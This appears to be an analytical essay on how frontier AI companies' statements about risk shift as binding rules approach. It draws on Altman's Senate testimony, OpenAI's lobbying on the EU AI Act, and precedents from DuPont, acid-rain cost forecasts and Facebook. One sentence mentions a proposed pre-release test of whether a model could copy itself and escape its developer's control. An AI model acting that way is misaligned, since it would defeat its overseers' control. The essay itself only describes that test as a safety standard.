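# How AI companies' statements about risk change as binding regulation approaches

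## What counts as a change in a company's risk statements

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that the government consider licensing powerful AI models (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Two years later he told a Senate committee that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have warned that their own technology could do great harm. Over the same years, lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and the US states have been writing binding rules for it, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty, a lawsuit or a power to stop a product. A company's risk rhetoric, which is what it says about the dangers of AI and what should be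 done about them, now bears on laws that the company will have to obey. Outsiders therefore have reason to watch for changes in that rhetoric and to be careful about what they call a change.

Altman said "disastrous" in answer to a question from Senator Ted Cruz about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and at the same hearing he agreed with another senator that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense. The remedy he favoured had clearly changed between his two appearances, but the two quotations don't show whether his view of the danger had changed.

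### Four things that can change

One kind of change is in the gravity of the stated risk, meaning how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, and a year later at one in a hundred, has made this kind of change. Few statements are this easy to compare. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman named two ways AI could go very badly. Without a comparable earlier statement, nobody can tell whether this warning was graver than before or only more specific.

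A company can also keep its tone and change the kind of risk it stresses. Companies usually stress catastrophe (such as a loss of human control over AI), misuse by criminals or hostile states, losing a technological race to China, or overregulation. The choice matters because catastrophe is a reason for caution, while losing to China is mostly a reason for speed. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of writings by AI executives, juxtaposes two statements by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In 2020 he wrote that good regulation would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability", and by 2025 he wanted policy that addressed risks "without stymying innovation". But a company can raise both kinds of fear in the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes Anthropic's leadership warning of national security dangers within two to three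 years while arguing that a pause in US development would hand power to adversaries.

A company can also change which remedy it supports, such as a published safety plan, an audit, a license, more money for government testing, or nothing new. It can also change which level of government it thinks should act. A developer may support a rule in Congress that it would oppose in the California legislature, and the two positions are often combined through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes one example, the Great American AI Act. Two members of Congress released this discussion draft in June 2026. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, so anyone who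 endorsed the whole draft was supporting both federal regulation and relief from state regulation.

An invented case shows how these come apart. Suppose a chief executive believes, and says in interviews, that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty disaster. A state senator introduces a bill under which a new state office must license every release. The executive thinks that the office would lack the expertise to judge the models, that the bill would lower the chance only to 9 percent, and that passing it would sap support for a federal testing law that could lower it to 5. So the company opposes the bill, and the executive repeats the 10 percent figure the same week. The stated danger has not budged; the quarrel is over the remedy and the level of government. Had the executive told the senator that talk of disaster was science fiction, that would have been a change in gravity.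 A register of who opposed the bill would look the same in both cases. (It would also look the same if the executive privately put the chance at one in a thousand. Opposition to a bill is weak evidence about beliefs in either direction.)

### How near the rule is, and what it requires

A company's reasons for speaking depend on how far a rule has progressed. Before a bill is drafted, support commits a company to very little because nobody knows the threshold, the penalty or the agency. Once a legislator introduces a bill, companies can argue over clauses. If one chamber passes it, the text is more likely to become binding, so any change to it matters more. Once both chambers have passed it, a governor or president signs or vetoes it. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same senator. Before a signed law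 takes effect, companies can still press for delay, lenient guidance or preemption. Enforcement is the last stage, when an authority can open a case against a particular company.

Comparing a company's positions on a bill requires knowing which version each position was about, because bills change as they advance. CSIS found that US state bills on frontier AI tend to lose their most controversial provisions along the way. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to SB 53 that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it from the final text. New York's RAISE Act also began with such a requirement, but the signed version omits it. A company that opposed the July text of SB 53 and accepted the final one need not have changed its mind.

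The type of rule matters as much as the stage. Four types come up again and again:

| Type of rule | What the developer must do | Who judges, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Publish safety plans or report incidents | Regulators and the public, after the fact; nobody approves the model |
| Audit | Let an independent party check its models or safety work | The auditor, on a schedule that the law sets |
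| Liability, for instance under a duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | A court, usually after the harm |
| Pre-release approval | Obtain clearance or a license | A public authority, before release |

Transparency rules have spread most widely. All nine frameworks in CSIS's comparison, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's own proposal, called for a published safety framework. Audit requirements have been less successful, though Illinois kept mandatory audits in SB 315. A clause in the earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models has also been removed.

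Distinguishing these types makes some apparent reversals harder to classify. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead. By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also backed a bill that month to require independent reviews of AI models. The move from voluntary to mandatory measures is clear, but whether OpenAI also reversed its position on approvals depends on what a "gate" is. If an official can block a release, the gate is a form of approval and OpenAI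 has abandoned the June position. If the developer only has to run a prescribed test and file the result, the two positions are compatible.

Praise for a voluntary scheme doesn't fit any of the four rows, because a company can withdraw from such a scheme without legal penalty. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", but that review was voluntary.

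### Statements and their audiences

Executives choose the subject of their own essays and have a good deal of control over interviews, but senators choose the subject of testimony. Some committees also put witnesses under oath, as the Senate Judiciary subcommittee did in 2023. A witness who knowingly lies under oath can be charged with perjury, though the oath does little to constrain opinions about what Congress should do. A single appearance can also produce different written and spoken statements. The written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) told senators that the capabilities of advanced AI would also create "new risk areas". In the room, Altman departed from the written text, opened with a story about growing up with a computer in St. Louis, and did not mention danger. The change from 2023 therefore looks sharper to a reader who has only the speech.

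Position letters go to a legislator or governor about a particular bill, often with requested amendments. They are the best evidence of what remedy a company wants, but may contain nothing about how serious it thinks the risk is. Consultation replies answer a government's questions, so their content is shaped by the government's agenda. In their policy submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed partnership with government on security, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes requests for "classified threat intelligence". The only record of a private meeting is usually what the participants choose to disclose. On July 29, 2026, Altman met members of Congress and afterwards told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). His remark is evidence of what he wanted the public to hear,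 which may differ from what was said in the meetings.

Trade-group letters are the hardest to attribute to any one company. Scholars have argued over this in the case of Medicare, the US health insurance program for the elderly that Congress passed in 1965. Chapin (2019), endorsing work by the political scientist Peter Swenson, notes that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. On that view, a hostile letter may overstate the members' opposition. A mild letter can also understate a group's opposition. *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (Broockman 2019) cites the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, which signed a joint statement that raised no objection to Medicare as a whole, although it had called the program "socialistic legislation" a year earlier.

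Securities filings are another category of risk statement, written for investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined the annual reports that US-listed companies file with the securities regulator and found that more than 43 percent now mention AI risks, about seven times the share in 2022. The risks they mention are mainly legal and competitive. Few of these companies build frontier models, but even for those that do, a filing that focuses on legal and competitive risks does not show that the company has stopped worrying about catastrophe, because investors mainly need to know what could cost them money.

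A sound comparison is between statements of the same kind, such as two letters or two pieces of testimony. Even then, two texts are weak evidence of a change. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* found that five of the seven authors it studied grew more favourable to the doctrine over time, but it cautions against reading much into differences between two texts by the same author, particularly when they appeared close together.

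### Five explanations for a shift

When a company's risk statements show a real change, most critics' first explanation is that the company is saying whatever it expects will bring the law closest to its interests. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) gives the classic account of the difficulty this creates. A stated position may be "induced" or "strategic", meaning that it accommodates what is achievable and does not reflect what the speaker wants. *The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) sorts the possible motives. A business may back a tolerable bill to prevent a worse one, trade its support for a place in the negotiations, shape a law to influence later politics, or oppose a bill it likes in the hope of concessions.

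A company acting strategically can therefore support regulation as easily as oppose it. Researchers writing in ProMarket found that larger US firms are significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules whose costs are fixed, since they can spread those costs over more sales. If a company's support is strategic, it should back a modest alternative when a stronger bill becomes likely to pass, and that support should fade once the stronger bill is no longer a threat. Its message should also vary with the audience.

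A company that honestly objects to a bill's design should still describe the risk as being as serious as it did before. It names particular clauses, makes the same complaint about similar clauses in other places, and drops its opposition when legislators fix them. A company bargaining for concessions will also name clauses, but it tends to find new faults after the legislature grants the amendments, when an honest objector would have little left to say.

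If a company is responding to new evidence about risk, its statements should first change in how serious they say the risk is or what kind of risk they describe, and then in the remedy they propose. The change should follow a test result or an incident, regardless of the legislative calendar, and should reach every audience, including the company's own engineers, who should see it as stricter safeguards. Other developers who have seen the same evidence should also change their statements, at least somewhat. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation in September 2026. The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the company cited unpredictable behaviour in autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

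Companies may also change their statements to suit a new political audience. This explanation is similar to strategy, but the changes would follow elections more than bills. Companies would adopt the vocabulary of whoever holds power, and several should do so at about the same time, even with no bill pending. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators at the 2025 hearing as largely friendly and deferential. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who said the discussion had shifted from reining AI in under President Biden to building it out under President Trump. If this explanation is right, the older themes should return when power changes hands or when the people in power start to worry.

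The remaining possibility is a change within the company, such as new leadership, new investors, the departure of safety staff or a different line of business. Drawing on climate policy, Drahos argues in *Breaking ranks* that stakeholder pressure can also change a firm's real preferences, and that a business coalition is most likely to split when firms with low adjustment costs come under such pressure. A shift of this kind should begin with one company while its competitors keep their positions. It should also last, and appear in letters and private meetings as well as in interviews.

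To tell such cases apart, Broockman advises tracing what an actor says as its circumstances vary across time and audiences. In the Medicare case, this method showed that business groups proposed narrower plans as passage became likely, although they opposed the program itself. Swenson reads the same history as evidence of real business support, so the method does not settle every dispute. It works best when circumstances change one at a time, which seldom happens in AI policy. When OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, it had new concerns about its agents and a model at its own "critical" level for cyber capability, and Congress was about to adjourn. New evidence and strategy would both predict a stronger call for rules that month, but they predict different statements from the company after Congress adjourns.

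## What earlier industries said when rules were coming

Chemical makers, power companies and social media firms faced new laws before AI developers did. Their records are longer, and some show how dangerous the product was or how much the rule cost.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of US production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces what DuPont said over the next two decades. At first DuPont told Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for more research. It pledged to stop production if credible research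 showed a significant threat. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

The aerosol market collapsed anyway, and Freon became a low-margin business. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist them. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

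British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. By September 1986, DuPont had greatly changed the remedy it supported but only slightly changed its account of the danger. In a position statement that month, it now supported an international agreement to limit emissions, although it still saw "no immediate hazard" in their current level. It reasoned that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, and that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times that level.

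DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required a 50 percent cut in CFC production. Three US senators then asked it to stop making CFCs altogether, and in March 1988 its chairman refused. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes his reply that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". An international panel that included DuPont's own atmospheric scientist then reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. Within a week of the report, DuPont's senior managers announced a complete phase-out. The timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* puts this reversal three weeks after the chairman's refusal.

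In a 2007 statement to a House committee, DuPont credited the decision to the scientific consensus in the panel's report. One of its officials had earlier testified that nobody discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the commercial decision dated from 1986. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the engineering to make them. But customers would not pay that price while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so the new market depended on a law. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007) reports that the substitutes eventually earned more than Freon.

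The timing in March 1988 favours DuPont's account, because its commercial interests did not change between refusing the senators and agreeing. But aircraft measurements had linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole the previous autumn, months before the chairman wrote his letter. DuPont officials also knew that the panel's findings would soon lead to stricter rules. New evidence probably explains the date of the reversal, and the company could make it in under a week because it had the prospect of selling substitutes.

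DuPont's later statements also fit both explanations. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's database, DuPont testified that bringing the phase-out forward to mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. By then the company had new measurements from the Arctic and had made more progress on substitutes. Meanwhile, it resisted limits on HCFCs, substitutes that also harmed the ozone layer, though much less. It argued that customers would keep using CFCs for longer without HCFCs, a fair point that also suited the company.

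### Forecasts of what a rule will cost

In 1990 Congress ordered power plants to cut sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and let them trade permits to emit it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports early industry forecasts as high as $1,500 for each ton removed. By the time of the paper, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Scrubbers, which clean a plant's exhaust, had worked better than engineers expected, and plants had learned to burn much more low-sulfur coal in old boilers. Railroad deregulation would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law, so exaggeration doesn't explain the whole gap. A permit price is also a marginal cost, which analysts often confuse with an average cost.

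In an odder case from the same source, one estimate was that an official limit on the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was in place, the farmers found ways to adapt and had to destroy three.

Anecdotes like these are easy to cherry-pick, so a count is more useful. In the published version of their study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared government agencies' forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3. The researchers deliberately left out industry's own figures because companies may overstate costs for strategic reasons, so the count is often poor evidence for the claim that industry exaggerates the cost of regulation.

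The EPA and the workplace safety agency underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. But agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Many rules cost less in total than estimated because they achieved less than planned, so a low total doesn't show that a rule was cheap. After a 1976 standard for coke ovens, for instance, industry spent far less than expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

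There is less evidence on industry's own forecasts. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, who compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with the spending companies later reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Agencies also get much of their data from the companies they regulate. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, blames poor industry data for inflating official estimates.

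An industry's cost forecast can be wrong without being dishonest. Companies may not discover the cheapest way to comply until they have to look for it. Protests can also delay a rule while the cost of complying falls, so a rule that looks cheap when it finally arrives might have cost nearly as much as industry said if it had come at once. Agencies generally leave discouraged investment and slower innovation out of their estimates. AI developers often complain about these costs, and the 28 rules can't be used to test whether those complaints are exaggerated.

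### Facebook asks for regulation

Facebook, now Meta, is the one company in these cases that also became a frontier developer. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, which called for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and users' ability to move their data between services (data portability). He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with sanctions for companies that break the rules. *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (Meyer, 2019) called this "a huge shift" and linked it to the GDPR and to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data.

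Zuckerberg also objected to privacy rules that vary "significantly by country and state". NPR Illinois, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reported that Facebook's top lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had told a closed trade-association meeting the year before that California's coming privacy law would be a bigger problem than the GDPR if other states copied it. If they were right, Zuckerberg's op-ed endorsed the rules that Facebook considered the smaller problem. The GDPR already bound the company in Europe, while many American competitors would have had to pay to comply from scratch.

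Facebook's conduct on state bills was mixed. Mic's *Facebook ceases fighting a data privacy bill in California* reports that it dropped its opposition to the California bill, while an Illinois business council on which it sat backed an amendment to weaken that state's facial recognition law. Lobbying disclosures add limited detail. Facebook spent $69,000 on lobbying in Connecticut in 2017, but Sludge (2018) found that the filings gave the subject only as "technology" issues.

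After the op-ed, technology companies became heavily involved in writing state privacy laws. The Register (2022) reported that companies lobbying state lawmakers sometimes drafted the bills themselves. Issue One (2023), a campaign group, studied seven states and described lobbyists supplying ready-made text and responding to strong proposals with many weaker ones. Both accounts cover the industry as a whole, so they are weak evidence about Facebook.

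The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) compared Facebook's other proposals with the company's existing practice and found that most would require things it already did, such as publishing its content standards and letting users appeal when it removed a post. Facebook spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020. Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced several technology bills, complained that the company did little to help pass any of them and kept funding groups that worked against them. Facebook also reportedly lobbied in private against the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising that it supported in public.

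Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Complying with many different state laws is expensive, even for a company that accepts the purpose of each one. Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform regulation, told The Markup that on data portability, Facebook mostly wanted someone in authority to settle questions where European rules conflicted. Facebook's conduct on the Honest Ads Act is harder to excuse, because the company reportedly took opposite positions on the bill with different audiences.

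### Why companies volunteer, and why they back rules

Companies facing a possible law often restrain themselves first. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game in three stages. Firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which costs them money and effort. Then the firms produce and sell under whatever rules result. Consumers stay out of politics if

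U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f,

where U is the value a consumer places on an outcome, V is the voluntary cut, M is the further cut that a law would add, m is the consumer's spending on lobbying and f is the cost of getting organised.

Suppose that a law would be worth $100 to each consumer and that campaigning for it would cost each of them $60. They would campaign, because each would gain $40. Now suppose the firms first make a voluntary cut worth $50 to each consumer, and that a campaign after that would bring the total cuts to $105. Each consumer would then gain $45 by campaigning and $50 by not campaigning, so they don't campaign. Each is $10 better off than if the firms had done nothing, and the firms have avoided the law. If organising is too hard for consumers, the firms have no reason to volunteer anything, and if it is very easy, buying consumers off may cost too much.

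As evidence, Maxwell and colleagues cite a 40 percent fall in releases of seventeen toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992, which no law required. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they treat as a measure of the threat of regulation. But firms may have had other motives. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a company may also cut pollution voluntarily in the hope of fewer inspections.

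The finding that consumers benefit assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its equipment. If an AI company drops a voluntary commitment once legislators lose interest, the public is left without either the commitment or a law.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much voluntary measures reduce demand for laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less keen on strict regulation, especially when a whole industry joined. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people and found little such effect. Telling people about Coca-Cola's plastic pledges had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit bills,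 and telling them about Walmart's efforts to protect bees raised support for pesticide rules by about 3 points out of 100. When they repeated the earlier experiment, they found no effect in the full sample. But they tested only the general public, and a company trying to stop a bill may care more about officials.

Companies also have reasons to support a binding rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, uses the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competitors for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that the two groups disagree about the details. Bootleggers would not support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because they want to limit competition without reducing drinking. His best modern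 example is a 1977 law that required scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one burning clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed it, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, because it removed the advantage of their cleaner western rivals.

DuPont's position in 1986 was close to the bootleggers', except that the ozone hole was real and the treaty reduced CFCs. An observer can't infer much about whether a rule is good from a company's commercial motive for supporting it. But the motive is a reason to read the clauses closely, since a company that wants protection from competitors will care most about the ones that burden those competitors.

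### Where the comparison fails

Tobacco companies spent decades disputing that smoking causes cancer, and oil companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. AI developers, by contrast, have often warned that their own products are dangerous. Their warnings are harder to interpret than a tobacco company's admission would have been. A cigarette maker that admitted its product was deadly invited lawsuits and gave customers a reason to quit, whereas an AI executive who warns that a model could become dangerously capable is also telling investors that it will be capable. This is one reason critics suspect such warnings of serving regulatory capture.

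Outside scientists could also measure the ozone layer without DuPont's permission, and their results eventually forced a decision. AI developers control much of the access to their unreleased models, and the worst harms they describe have not happened, so outsiders have less evidence to check their warnings against.

DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements, but a frontier developer that asks for strict rules is asking for limits on its main product, with no replacement to sell. Any commercial gain has to come from elsewhere, such as rules that cost its rivals more or a single federal law in place of fifty state laws. In this respect, Facebook in 2019 is a closer precedent than DuPont.

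## The EU AI Act drafts and the calls for licensing, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the officials drafting the law to keep its products out of the strictest category. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models. Critics compared the two requests and accused the company of hypocrisy.

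### A law written around uses

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that the law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the duties, limited-risk uses require some disclosure, and all other uses carry no specific obligations. The opening article of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) set "specific requirements for high-risk AI systems" and obligations for their operators. An annex listed the fields where a use could count as high-risk, including hiring and education. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

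The Commission had settled on this approach in a February 2020 white paper, where it judged an application by its sector and intended use. According to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), that white paper drew on academic debates about one specific kind of automated system, so the 2021 draft did not fit the newest AI.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model can summarise a novel or screen job applicants. A ten-person firm might build a screening tool on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. If the law covers only the finished tool, the firm has to show that its tool is accurate and well documented, although it did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data. If the law covers the model itself, OpenAI has to meet high-risk requirements for a model that most customers use for harmless tasks.

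The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, repeated a warning in its brief *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that small businesses might find compliance too burdensome, or even impossible, if developers had no duties. The US government objected to placing duties on developers. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes an informal paper in which the government told the EU that developers may have "limited visibility" into how customers use their systems. The government also said that risk-management duties for all developers would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. Both objections had merit, since developers understand the model but it is their customers who know how it is used. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, proposed that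 developers and customers share responsibility.

Meanwhile, lawmakers were amending the draft. The Council of the EU (2021), which represents the national governments, added a separate article on general-purpose systems to its version. In April 2022 a draft report in the European Parliament proposed classifying systems that generate realistic text or video as high-risk. Two months later France, which then chaired the Council, proposed conditions under which the law would cover or exempt general-purpose systems.

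### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time that June. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME, June 20, 2023), quotes the Commission's record of the meeting, which he obtained through a freedom of information request. The employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what regulation they would prefer.

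OpenAI described it in September 2022, in a seven-page white paper for the Commission and the Council. OpenAI praised the EU for attempting a comprehensive law and accepted that AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone". "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though customers could put the model to high-risk uses. The paper asked for changes in four places:

| Provision in the drafts | What OpenAI wanted | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
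|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | An exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses, regularly assess misuse and take reasonable steps against it | No inherent high-risk label, but separate duties for "foundation models" |
| Generated text, audio or video that could pass for authentic | Removal from the high-risk list, with reliance on disclosure rules | The high-risk clause is gone |
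| A new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" | An exception for changes that make a system safer | Perrigo mentions no match |
| Education and employment | High-risk status only for systems used to make or inform important decisions about people | An exemption for systems that have no material effect on decisions or merely assist them |

OpenAI's most detailed argument was about general-purpose systems. Under the French proposal, a developer could avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI correctly pointed out that a developer could keep this exemption by not looking for misuse, and it supplied replacement wording.

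OpenAI also objected to repeating the conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the law's requirements, after each change. It feared this would delay fixes, for example to a filter for hate speech. As a safeguard, it proposed that if a change later turned out to be harmful, the developer would have to withdraw it and get a new assessment. OpenAI agreed that software used to make hiring decisions should be high-risk, but it wanted to exclude a customer's tool that helped people write job descriptions. It made a similar case for drafting exam questions that a teacher would then edit.

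Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now, who read the paper for TIME, summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". That summary is a little unfair, because the replacement wording would have made misuse assessments and safeguards legal conditions of the exemption. But OpenAI believed it already qualified for the exemption in the French text, and described its existing safeguards as "industry-leading". Like most of Facebook's proposals to Congress, the new conditions would probably have required little that the company proposing them was not already doing.

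"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. Three of the four requests resemble Parliament's text, but that does not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, and the US government had made a related argument. Some of the points, such as the one about job descriptions, were obvious enough for legislators to reach on their own. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then changed the debate. Showing that OpenAI influenced the text would require something like a negotiator's account of where an amendment came from.

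Parliament's text was also only a negotiating position, and it would still have placed duties on OpenAI. Developers of foundation models (powerful models trained on very large amounts of data) would have had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the late addition of this category. OpenAI also said it had written the 2022 paper at the request of EU policymakers, and that the draft had "evolved substantially" since then.

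### May 2023, day by day

On May 16 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He gave his fullest answer on remedies when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Altman said he would form an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" that could also revoke those licenses. He would also write safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the model against those standards.

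This was pre-release approval, the strictest type of rule. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was slightly more flexible. It suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not specify where that threshold should be.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and she praised the EU's draft for taking this approach. OpenAI had taken a similar position in Brussels the year before. O'Brien (2023) noted in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman and other executives welcomed some oversight but cautioned against heavy-handed rules. According to The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance*, Altman also warned the senators against stifling start-ups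 and open-source developers.

Altman described the danger more vaguely than the remedy. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a scientist on the same panel, said that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that things could go "quite wrong".

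Altman and two colleagues went further on May 22, writing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) of "the possibility of existential risk" from systems far more capable than any yet built. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect such systems and restrict their deployment. They opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below a significant capability threshold, and wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies".

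Two days later, on May 24, Altman commented on the AI Act after a panel discussion at University College London. He said the law was "not inherently flawed", but he had many criticisms, mainly of its high-risk category. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible" (Perrigo, 2023). On May 25 Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). On May 26 Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

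Altman's remark was milder than "blackmail" suggests, because he had said twice that OpenAI would try to comply. But as the head of a very popular service, he was still warning lawmakers about what might happen if they did not change the text. He withdrew the remark within two days, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI expected to leave.

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, but Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not.

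In two weeks, Altman went from warning of "significant harm" to warning of extinction. He had probably not become more worried, since the line Blumenthal read out dated from 2015. A senator had steered him towards jobs at the hearing, whereas the Center for AI Safety asked him to sign a sentence about extinction. That sentence mentioned no law, so executives who disagreed about licensing or the AI Act could all sign it.

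### The fight over foundation models

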